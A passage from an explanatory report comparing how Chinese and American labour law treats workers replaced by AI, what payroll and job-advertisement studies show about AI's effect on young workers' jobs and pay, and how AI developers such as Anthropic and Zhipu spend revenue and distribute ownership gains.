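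But these are mostly the company's own statements. Outsiders cannot inspect the algorithm, and a rider who has to log off one app after 12 hours can open another. Replacing fines with points may still lower a slow rider's pay, if riders with fewer points earn less. A good test of compliance would compare hours, accidents and pay per order before and after each change, but the platforms do not publish that data.

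### Unions and strikes in China

Chinese workers have little chance to bargain independently over such changes. Every legal union must belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. Striking is not a crime in itself, but no law protects strikers from dismissal, and the police can detain organisers for offences such as "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Police held Chen Guojiang, who ran chat groups that helped delivery riders, for most of 2021.

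The official federation offers workers some help. An employer must tell the union before it dismisses someone on its own initiative, and the union can object if the dismissal breaks the law. Union delegates also discussed the replacement of workers by AI at Shanghai's annual political meetings in February 2026, according to Workers' Daily, which the federation publishes. But the federation cannot credibly threaten a strike, and its leaders answer to a Party that wants companies to adopt AI quickly.

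This limits the Hangzhou ruling's effect. Zhou could enforce his rights alone because he had a written contract and a dated dismissal, and he persisted through three rounds of proceedings. Workers who want a say before their company buys AI would need collective bargaining, for which they depend on the federation. Shen Jianfeng has suggested collective controls on how employers gather and use workers' data, a modest proposal that would still require new law.

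### Zhou's case under American law

Suppose Zhou had worked for a private company in the United States, without a union or a contract that limited dismissal. In every state except Montana, employment is at will by default, so an employer may dismiss a worker for any lawful reason, including to replace the worker with cheaper software. The employer could also cut Zhou's pay for future work, as long as it told him first and still paid the minimum wage.

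| | China | Most US states |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting his pay by 40% | Needs his agreement | Lawful for future work |
| Dismissing him because AI is cheaper | Unlawful in his case | Lawful |
| Notice for one worker | 30 days or a month's pay, on some grounds | None required |
| Severance | Set by statute | Only if a contract or company policy provides it |
| Remedy | Double severance, or possibly his job back | None, unless the employer broke another law |

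The federal WARN Act requires 60 days' notice of some large layoffs. It applies when an employer with at least 100 full-time workers closes a site and cuts 50 or more jobs, lays off at least 500 people at one site, or lays off 50 to 499 people who make up at least a third of a site's workforce. An employer that ignores the law can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. Some states go further, and New Jersey requires severance in large layoffs. Neither the WARN Act nor New Jersey's law would cover the layoff of a single quality supervisor.

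Discrimination law would help Zhou only if the company had chosen him because of something like his race, sex, religion or disability, or had used a selection method that unjustifiably harmed people who share such a trait. At 35, he would be too young for the federal law against age discrimination, which protects workers aged 40 and over. An older colleague might have a case if the company had kept younger supervisors and replaced only the older ones.

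In the United States, the Chinese tech worker who was replaced by AI could probably claim unemployment insurance. WHRO's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) puts his salary at about $43,900 a year. In a state that pays half of a worker's previous wage for up to 26 weeks, he would get at most about $11,000, compared with his Chinese award of about $38,000. Chinese workers also have unemployment insurance, but the benefit is usually lower than the local minimum wage.

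A union contract could change the result in the United States. Many contracts allow dismissal only for good cause and set the order of layoffs, and a few address automation directly. In 2023 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas won severance of $2,000 per year of service from large casino companies for workers who lose their jobs to technology. East coast dockworkers secured limits on automated port machinery after a strike in 2024. Federal law protects most private-sector workers who organise or strike, although employers can permanently replace those who strike over pay. Only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, so union contracts protect few people in jobs like Zhou's.

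American workers therefore have more freedom to bargain collectively, while Chinese workers have stronger individual rights against dismissal. Which is worth more depends on the worker. An American dockworker with a powerful union may be better off than any Chinese employee, but an American office worker without a union would rather have Zhou's rights against dismissal.

One argument for the American rule is that employers who can dismiss people cheaply take less risk when they hire, which may help young workers and new companies. Strict dismissal rules can also push employers towards temporary contracts. But any such benefits are spread across the labour market and do not replace the income of the person who loses the job.

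### American proposals on layoffs and automated managers

No federal law requires American employers to say that AI caused a layoff. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on jobs eliminated, created or left unfilled because of AI. The bill would improve the government's data but would not provide dismissed workers with money or notice. The administration's AI Action Plan relies on research and retraining.

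As a first step, New York has since March 2025 asked employers, on its form for announcing large layoffs, whether technology or automation was a cause. By early 2026, reportedly, no company had ticked the box. AI may have caused none of these layoffs, but employers can describe almost any cut as restructuring, and they gain nothing from admitting that software replaced their staff.

States have gone further in regulating automated management, the use of software to hire, monitor, discipline or dismiss people. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that discriminates in employment decisions and required them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. California applied its existing discrimination rules to automated systems in October 2025. That month, Governor Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have prevented employers from relying solely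 on software to discipline or dismiss someone. He considered its restrictions too broad.

These laws concern how a company chooses whom to dismiss, not whether it may replace people with AI. A company that had a human manager review Zhou's file before replacing him with a model would comply with all of them.

Chinese employers now also have a reason to hide AI's role, because after the Hangzhou ruling, mentioning AI in a dismissal letter could cost them double severance. Some American companies may instead blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors would rather hear about new technology than weak sales. Employers' explanations for layoffs are therefore poor evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced in either country.

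## Studies of jobs and wages

American payroll records show that employment of young people is falling in the jobs AI can do best, while overall employment keeps growing. Chinese job advertisements have also shifted away from those occupations. Economists disagree about how much of either change AI caused, and their estimates depend heavily on which other factors they control for.

### How exposure studies work

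Most studies begin with AI exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. Researchers take a list of each occupation's tasks and have people or a language model rate each one. Bookkeepers score high and roofers low. The researchers then sort occupations by exposure into groups, often five (quintiles), and compare employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

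A plain comparison can confuse AI with the fortunes of particular companies. If software companies employ many exposed workers and have a bad year, exposed jobs will fall even if nobody uses AI. Economists can reduce this problem by comparing jobs within the same company, using an equation such as:

log(expected jobs) = a(company, group) + b(company, month) + g(group, month)

- a is the company's usual number of jobs in that exposure group.
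- b is anything that affects the whole company in that month, such as a lost customer or a higher cost of borrowing.
- g is the change in that exposure group since November 2022, compared with the least exposed group. This is the number the researchers want.

Suppose there are only two employers, and only two exposure groups.

| | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Exposed relative to less exposed |
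|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 400 → 288 | 100 → 80 | 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 |
| Hospital chain | 100 → 99 | 400 → 440 | 0.99 / 1.10 = 0.90 |
| Both together | 500 → 387 | 500 → 520 | 0.774 / 1.04 ≈ 0.74 |

In the combined figures, exposed jobs appear to have fallen 26% behind. Within each employer they fell only 10% behind, so g = log(0.90) ≈ −0.105. The rest of the gap arose because the employer with most of the exposed jobs was shrinking. Even the 10% may not be due to AI, since both employers might have moved their bookkeeping abroad.

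### Young workers in American payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of employers, from January 2021 to June 2026. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, puts the AI employment gap for young workers at 19%. Total employment at these companies grew by about 6% after November 2022, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

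The 19% applies to workers aged 22 to 25:

- Jobs in the two most exposed quintiles: 100 → 89
- Jobs in the three least exposed quintiles: 100 → 110
- Shortfall: (110 − 89) / 110 ≈ 19%

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19% of these younger workers lost their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%.

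The 19% is also a plain comparison, without the company adjustment in the equation above. Earlier versions of the study led with adjusted figures of 13% and then 16%. The researchers now prefer the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices, and on that measure the gap was 15% in July 2025. The stricter, adjusted estimates still point to a decline for young workers in exposed jobs, but they are less certain than the headline figure because their precision varies with the sample and they changed when the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations.

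The gap arose because companies hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. A dismissal rule like the one behind the Hangzhou ruling would therefore have done little to close the gap.

The strongest clue that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people give its Claude models, and whether Claude does the task for them or helps them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task. They found no similar decline in their main results for occupations where it mostly helps, although results from newer usage data were more mixed. Claude itself classified the conversations, and users of one company's product may not be typical.

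### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame the rate rises for most of the damage to jobs. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument about timing is serious. Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. Almost half of the decline in the number of young software and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023, and few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot so quickly.

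They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and nobody joins or leaves for a year, the 25-year-olds move into the next age group and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The group aged 22 to 25 therefore shrinks by a quarter, while the older groups stay the same size. Consistent with a general freeze, advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

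The argument was stronger when the data ended in 2025, because interest rates have since stabilised and fallen while the gap has kept widening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations by comparing young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at companies they could follow from 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Standard error |
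|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. But its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau paper, uses another method and attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to monetary policy. Hiring of young workers also dropped suddenly relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries around ChatGPT's release. Interest rates therefore probably explain part of the decline, but not most of it.

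Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic is another popular explanation. It can't account for much of the ADP result, because excluding computer occupations barely changes that result and excluding technology companies shrinks it only slightly. But the pandemic did distort the wider comparison. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and have lost about another 17 points since.

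Adjusting for education reduces the estimate most. With all three adjustments, the 95% range runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes zero. However, AI is especially good at knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so it may be hurting graduate jobs. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The true figure could lie anywhere between the estimates with and without this adjustment, and these data are not enough to determine where.

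Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring than the table suggests. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. A large difference in exposure to either AI or remote work, taken separately, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they considered the two together, the remote work effect remained and the AI effect mostly disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on the ADP data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The two teams measure seniority differently and use different records, so for now the result depends on the dataset.

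The ADP figures may also overstate the national trend. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mostly on education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are mostly larger employers, and young people they did not hire may have found work at smaller ones.

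Evidence from Denmark is more reassuring. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Employers had reorganised tasks and added new ones, such as checking AI's output. But the study period ended before the American gap most recently widened, and before AI agents could do much of a day's work unaided.

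### Job advertisements in China

Chinese researchers have no public equivalent of the ADP payroll records, so most study job advertisements. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 752.6 million advertisements posted on five recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. They used a language model to score tasks for AI exposure, then compared each occupation's share of all advertisements on the two largest platforms in late 2023 with its share in early 2026. One of the researchers works for a Shanghai technology company.

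More exposed occupations lost share. The slope was −1.33 on a scale where exposure runs from 0 to 1, so for two occupations that differ by 0.1:

- Predicted difference in log share: −1.33 × 0.1 = −0.133
- Predicted difference in share: e^(−0.133) − 1 ≈ −12%

That is a steep average, but occupations vary widely around it. The correlation is only −0.25, so exposure accounts for about 6% of the variation between occupations. Chen and colleagues say a business cycle could produce the same pattern, since sales jobs were among those that shrank most.

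They also checked whether employers were rewriting jobs to leave out the tasks AI can do. Employers advertised fewer of the jobs exposed to AI but, on average, described the remaining ones in much the same way. A Chinese accountant looking for work would thus find job descriptions similar to those of 2023, but accounting jobs would make up a smaller share of openings.

An occupation's share of job openings can fall while its number of openings rises, if total openings grow fast enough. Caixin's *Recruitment Data Suggests AI Has Yet to Hurt Hiring of Coders* (2026) reports that advertisements for software engineers on Boss Zhipin, a large recruitment platform, rose 10.9% in the first four months of 2026 from a year earlier. The figure comes from the platform's owner, which benefits when hiring looks busy. It also covers a different period from the study by Chen and colleagues, so the two findings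 do not contradict each other.

An earlier report by Peking University and the recruitment site Zhaopin, which Li (2025) described in China Daily, found the same broad pattern. Job advertisements fell more between 2022 and 2024 in occupations with higher exposure. Editing and translation had an exposure score of 0.89.

He and Li (2026), in *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化*, tried to show cause as well as correlation. They took 7,339 Zhaopin advertisements from 2022 and 2023 and estimated a version of the exposure regression:

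log(openings) = β × (exposure × after) + company and province controls + fixed effects

"Openings" is the number of vacancies in an advertisement, and "after" equals 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. The fixed effects control for lasting differences between occupations and between industries in each province, and for changes that affect every job in a given month. β was −0.130 for all jobs, −0.203 for routine jobs and −0.066 for other jobs. He and Li describe these as declines of 13%, 20% and 7%, though the exact conversion for routine jobs is e^(−0.203) − 1 ≈ −18%. Each figure is the change for one extra unit of exposure, not a fall in total hiring.

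Among routine jobs, the decline was almost entirely in posts that asked for less than a year's experience, much as in the United States. It occurred in private companies but not in state-owned ones. State companies may be slower to adopt AI, or officials may expect them to keep hiring, but the advertisements don't show which explanation is right.

He and Li may not have isolated AI's effect. Beijing abandoned most of its zero-Covid controls in December 2022, the month their "after" period begins. Reopening helped restaurants, shops and factories, where exposure to AI is low, so exposed jobs would have fallen behind even without AI. He and Li found no difference in trends before December 2022, but that check can't rule out another cause that began that month. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in China, and the first Chinese chatbots to clear the new filing rules did not open to the public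 until the end of August 2023. Their outcome measure also misses employers that stopped advertising jobs altogether.

### Companies that adopt AI

Another approach is to compare companies that adopt AI with those that do not. Peng (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Application and Enterprise Employment*, searched the annual reports of Chinese listed companies for signs of AI use, mostly of older kinds such as image recognition. Companies that used more AI employed more people, because they became more productive, won business and expanded. Companies in the same industry that did not use AI lost jobs.

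These findings are consistent if adopters take customers from their competitors. Suppose an industry has two companies with 1,000 workers each. One adopts AI and grows to 1,100, while the other shrinks to 850 as a result. The adopter has 10% more workers, but the industry has 1,950, which is 2.5% fewer. A study that used the second company as its benchmark would report that AI raised the adopter's employment by 25 percentage points, because it would add the 15% loss that AI caused at the second company to the adopter's 10% gain.

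Selection bias also makes AI's effect on hiring look larger. Companies that are already growing can more easily afford AI, and their managers have more reason to promote their technology in annual reports, so some of the extra hiring would have happened without AI. Listed companies are also larger and better financed than most Chinese employers, so the result may not apply to a small workshop. Peng found the benefit only where lower prices attract many more customers and the technology suits the company's work. The growth also favoured high- and low-skilled workers over middle-skilled ones.

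Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, examined the résumés of 62 million workers at more than 280,000 American companies. They counted companies as adopters if they had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI, and found that junior employment at these companies fell sharply after adoption. This doesn't contradict Peng, who counted all employees and studied earlier technology. Selection could also distort the finding on junior staff, for instance if companies that already planned to cut them were the keenest to hire AI integrators.

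### Pay

AI could raise workers' pay by making them more productive, but in the ADP data it mostly has not raised base salaries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear link with exposure. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations, so they may miss some gains. Employers also rarely cut salaries, which can delay any fall in pay.

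Advertised pay in China has risen with exposure. He and Li estimate increases of about 3% for routine jobs and 8% for other jobs for each unit of exposure. But competition for each opening also increased, so a smaller share of applicants could get the higher pay. Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, compared listed companies' job advertisements in the year before and the year after Chinese language models appeared. Companies offered more money but also asked for better qualifications and longer experience, so the higher advertised pay does not necessarily mean that equally qualified workers were offered more.

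Household surveys avoid this problem because they record what people actually earn. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) combined a national survey from 2016 to 2022 with counts of AI-related advertisements in each city. An extra 1,000 advertisements was associated with wages about 0.2% to 0.3% higher, or 20 to 30 yuan a month for someone earning 10,000. Women gained about 0.5% to 0.7%, mostly in service and less skilled jobs, while men showed no measurable gain. These benefits appeared only in the main AI cities.

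This finding is the best sign in these studies that AI's gains have reached ordinary Chinese workers, but it is limited. The wage data stop in 2022, so they provide almost no evidence about chatbots. The researchers also measured demand for people who build or run AI, and a city that attracts employers seeking these workers may be prospering for other reasons. They controlled for many differences between cities, but not for every local boom.

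### Youth unemployment

Young people's unemployment rates are worrying in both countries, but the published figures cover different groups.

| Group | Unemployment rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| China, ages 25–29 | 7.7% | March 2026 |
| China, ages 16–24, excluding students | 17.8% | July 2025 |
| United States, ages 16–24 | 10.8% | July 2025 |
| United States, ages 22–27 | 7.4% | 2025 |
| United States, recent graduates aged 22–27 | 4.8% | 2025 |

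The unemployment rate for Chinese aged 25 to 29 was up from 7.2% a year earlier and was the highest since the government began publishing it separately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unemployment Engulfs Key Chinese Age Group as AI Use Spreads* (2026). The article cites seasonal pressures and the effects of the war in Iran as well as AI. The American figures for ages 22 to 27 come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Iscenko and Curto Millet report them. The July figures come from the two governments' statistics offices.

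China's unemployment rate for ages 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3% in June 2023, and the National Bureau of Statistics then stopped publishing it. When the bureau resumed publication in January 2024, it had removed students from the count, and the rate for December 2023 was 14.9%. There is a case for leaving out students who only want part-time work. But because the definition changed, the drop from 21.3% to 14.9% is not evidence that the job market improved. The new rate is also not directly comparable with the American one, which includes students who are looking for work.

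China's headline unemployment rate also covers only towns and cities, so a migrant who loses a factory job and goes home to the family farm is no longer counted. Anyone who worked for at least an hour in the survey week counts as employed, including a graduate who delivers a few meals while looking for an office job. The American survey has a similar rule, but it matters more in China, where so many people who lose other work turn to delivery and ride-hailing apps. Neither country's youth unemployment rate measures how many young people have taken a worse job because AI reduced the number of better ones.

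### How to isolate the effect of a rule

These studies compare occupations, companies or cities and treat the law as background, and none of them measures how AI regulation affected jobs or pay. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Create More and Better Jobs*, Cai Fang (2025) argues that Chinese law should steer AI towards creating work and keep humans in charge of decisions on mass dismissals. He gives reasons but does not estimate how many jobs this would save.

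The October 2026 employment guidelines could provide a test if provinces carry them out at different times. If some provinces begin serious job-risk assessments of AI projects in 2027 and others wait until 2028, a researcher could index the number of young workers in each group of jobs to 100 before the change and count them again a year later.

| | Early provinces | Late provinces | Difference |
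|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 100 → 94 | 100 → 90 | +4 |
| Less exposed jobs | 100 → 103 | 100 → 102 | +1 |

The early provinces did four points better in exposed jobs. But they also did one point better in jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests that their economies were slightly stronger. Subtracting that one point leaves an estimated effect of three points. The less exposed jobs serve the same purpose here as the company term in the first equation.

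The estimate would be credible only if the two groups of provinces had followed similar trends for several years beforehand. If some provinces acted early because their job markets were collapsing, the rule would look harmful. Companies could also move their automation projects to a province without assessments, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. Researchers would also need payroll or social insurance records, since job advertisements can't show whether anyone kept a job.

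American states offer more opportunities for research because their laws start on different dates. Illinois has restricted discriminatory AI in employment decisions since January 2026, so researchers could compare hiring in its border counties with hiring just across the state line. The frontier safety laws apply to only a few developers and do not address replacing workers, so any effect on total employment would probably be too small to detect.

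In the ADP data, employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell by about 21% in the West and 7% in the South. California is in the West and has some of the country's strictest AI rules, but SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, after most of the decline. A regional comparison would therefore be misleading without figures from before the law took effect. Employment also fell most in the states where people use Claude most, which is a more plausible explanation than regulation.

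The effect of China's filing rules is harder to measure because they took effect in every province at once, leaving none for comparison. A researcher could instead compare hiring for public chatbots, which need a filing, with hiring for in-house tools, which do not. But as Sheehan notes, some companies responded to the rules by moving into industrial applications. The comparison group would therefore have gained workers because of the rules, and the estimate would overstate the jobs lost. Peng's comparison could overstate job gains in a similar way.

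National totals can't replace studies of jobs and wages, because so much else differs between the two countries. A faster rise in Chinese youth unemployment, for example, could come from the property slump, trade disputes or a larger class of graduates. Even the spread of AI is hard to compare, because surveys in the two countries cover different companies and ask about different things. Xinhua reports that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while a US Census Bureau survey put use among large businesses at about 12% in the third quarter of that year.

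## Company accounts, ownership, taxes and prices

Wage studies have so far found few gains from AI for ordinary workers. Company accounts show that developers pass much of their revenue on to computing suppliers. The developers' owners have made fortunes, but more from rising share prices than from profits. Users probably gain a lot too, because many AI services are free or cost far less than people would be willing to pay.

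### How developers spend their revenue

Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic did so in New York in November. Both had to publish their accounts, which private rivals such as DeepSeek don't have to do. Anthropic's figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Zhipu's come from Caixin (2025) and SiliconANGLE (2025).

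| | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Zhipu, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,163 million | $16,286 million | $27 million |
| Largest cost | Computing, $2,334 million | Computing, $8,945 million | Research, $228 million |
| Operating loss | About $2,100 million | $693 million | Not compared |
| Net loss | $12,969 million | $80,748 million | $329 million |

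For each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent slightly more than a dollar:

- Computing and infrastructure: 8,945 / 16,286 ≈ 55 cents
- Staff, sales and everything else: (16,286 + 693 − 8,945) / 16,286 ≈ 49 cents
- Operating loss: 693 / 16,286 ≈ 4 cents

Parekh calculates that computing cost Anthropic $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when the company made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company attributing the loss to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

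Some cloud companies own part of the AI developers they supply. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, hold large stakes in it and sell its models to their own customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including theirs, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The marketplaces deduct a fee before passing the money on. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI, which it partly owns. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. A cloud company can therefore profit from an AI developer that is losing money.

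Anthropic's staff get a much smaller share of revenue than its computing suppliers do, but they are few and very well paid. The company's adjusted profit leaves out share-based pay and the donation charge. In the third quarter it came to 15% of revenue, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If those were the only adjustments, share-based pay can be estimated from the other figures:

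- Adjusted profit: 0.15 × $17.0 billion ≈ $2.5 billion
- Gap between that and the operating loss: $2.5 billion + $0.6 billion ≈ $3.1 billion
- Share-based pay: $3.1 billion − $2.0 billion ≈ $1.1 billion

With about 5,300 employees, that is around $200,000 each for three months, on top of their salaries.

Zhipu is far smaller than Anthropic and was still at a stage Anthropic had passed, spending more than eight times its revenue on research. About 70% of that spending went to computing services, according to its prospectus. MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu, reported revenue of $53 million and a loss of $512 million for the first nine months of 2025. Most of the loss came from revaluing its preference shares, and its adjusted loss was about $186 million.

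None of the three companies is likely to have owed much corporate income tax for these periods, because that tax is on profits. Tax authorities collect more from profitable suppliers such as Nvidia, which designs most of the chips and made a profit of about $120 billion in the year to January 2026.

### Paper losses and paper gains

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly five times its revenue, but its operations brought in more cash than they used. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's shares rose in value, the amount it owed the noteholders also rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense.

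| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments | $72.4 billion |
| Similar charge on agreements to sell notes | About $8.8 billion |
| Other items, net | About −$1.1 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion |

The noteholders gained roughly what the company recorded as a loss. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the company's operating cash flow for the period as $3.93 billion and its adjusted operating profit as $1.62 billion.

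Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on which of these numbers one uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the company is profitable and points out that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs calls its business model "terribly unprofitable". The cash figures support Mowshowitz for now, but adjusted profit leaves out share-based pay, which costs existing owners by diluting their stakes. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Tully found that it cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion of contracts he examined, so it must pay those suppliers even if sales disappoint.

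Zhipu's shares also rose while it was losing money. It sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 in January. In July it offered 19.8 million more at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698, 7% to 13% below the latest closing price (The Standard, 2026). That discount implies a closing price of about HK$1,826, almost 16 times the January price. The July offer could raise about seven times as much money as the January sale from roughly half as many shares.

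### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at that price, while Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gave $1.27 trillion. The two figures imply different numbers of shares:

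- $1.27 trillion / $97.17 ≈ 13.1 billion shares
- $1.75 trillion / $97.17 ≈ 18.0 billion shares

The smaller number is consistent with the shares that already existed. The larger one probably adds employees' options, share awards and other rights to receive shares later. The table uses the smaller number and the stakes the company projected shortly before the sale. It takes the founders' holdings from *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

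| Owner | Share of existing stock | Value at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | About $187 billion |
| Google | 13.7% | About $174 billion |
| Seven founders together | About 12.8% | About $162 billion |
| Buyers in the initial offering | About 7.5% | About $95 billion |
| Everyone else, including over 400 venture investors | About 51% | About $650 billion |
| Employees' options and awards | Mostly additional to existing stock | Over $270 billion |

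Dividing $270 billion by 5,300 employees gives about $51 million each, but this average is misleading because some of the holders have left the company and early employees own far more than recent recruits. Cameron cites an estimate that about 600 people hold more than $100 million each.

These values change quickly. The shares fell to about $85 the next afternoon, cutting the value of the existing stock by roughly $160 billion. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor, told Newsweek that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". Owners who can't sell yet may never receive the sum in the table.

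Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than its founders do but generally have no votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust without a financial stake chooses most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. Its directors could therefore lawfully give up some profit for safety, but this structure does not give the public a share of the money.

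### How $100 billion would reach American households

Many Americans own AI companies indirectly, through funds that hold Amazon, Google or Nvidia. When those companies rise in value, the gains therefore go to more people than Anthropic's staff and early backers, but very unevenly. According to the Federal Reserve's household wealth accounts for 2025, the richest 1% held about half of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half held about 1%.

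Suppose the value of listed AI companies rises by $100 billion. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- Foreigners own 20% of the companies, which leaves $80 billion for Americans.
- American households own these companies in the same proportions as shares in general.
- There are 134 million households.
- Nobody sells and nobody pays tax on the gain.

| Households, by wealth | Share of household stock | Gain for the group | Average gain per household |
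|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | $40.0 billion | About $29,900 |
| Next 9% | 37% | $29.6 billion | About $2,450 |
| Next 40% | 12% | $9.6 billion | About $180 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $0.8 billion | About $12 |

A household in the top 1% would gain about 2,500 times as much as one in the poorer half. The Fed's share figures leave out workplace retirement accounts such as 401(k)s, so the true gain for the middle groups is larger. But even counting retirement accounts, only 58% of families owned any shares in the Fed's 2022 survey.

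If Anthropic's value rose by the same $100 billion, even fewer people would benefit directly. Amazon and Google would gain about $28 billion on paper and the seven founders about $13 billion. Amazon's and Google's gains would then spread among their own shareholders, roughly as in the table.

### State and private owners in China

Some of the Chinese state's investments in AI companies have done very well. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that eleven large investors paid HK$2.98 billion for 70% of Zhipu's Hong Kong share offering. They included Beijing's "core state-owned capital", insurance companies and public investment funds. If all eleven had kept their shares until 8 July, their combined stake would have been worth about HK$47 billion. CGTN does not give the state's part of that sum.

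Chinese AI developers also have private owners. According to Caproasia (2026), Zhipu's controlling shareholders are Tang Jie, a founder, and Liu Debing, its chairman. Alibaba and Tencent, which have many foreign shareholders, have also invested in several of the new AI companies. An American pension fund can therefore gain when a Chinese developer rises in value.

Ordinary Chinese households have less access to these gains. Mainland individuals generally need at least 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in their accounts to buy Hong Kong shares through the official trading link. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that Zhipu planned to raise another 15 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, which has the same minimum and also requires two years' trading experience. Smaller savers can buy funds, but most have little money in shares. In a 2019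 central bank survey of about 30,000 urban households, homes made up 59% of their assets and financial assets only 20%. The richest tenth held 47.5% of total assets.

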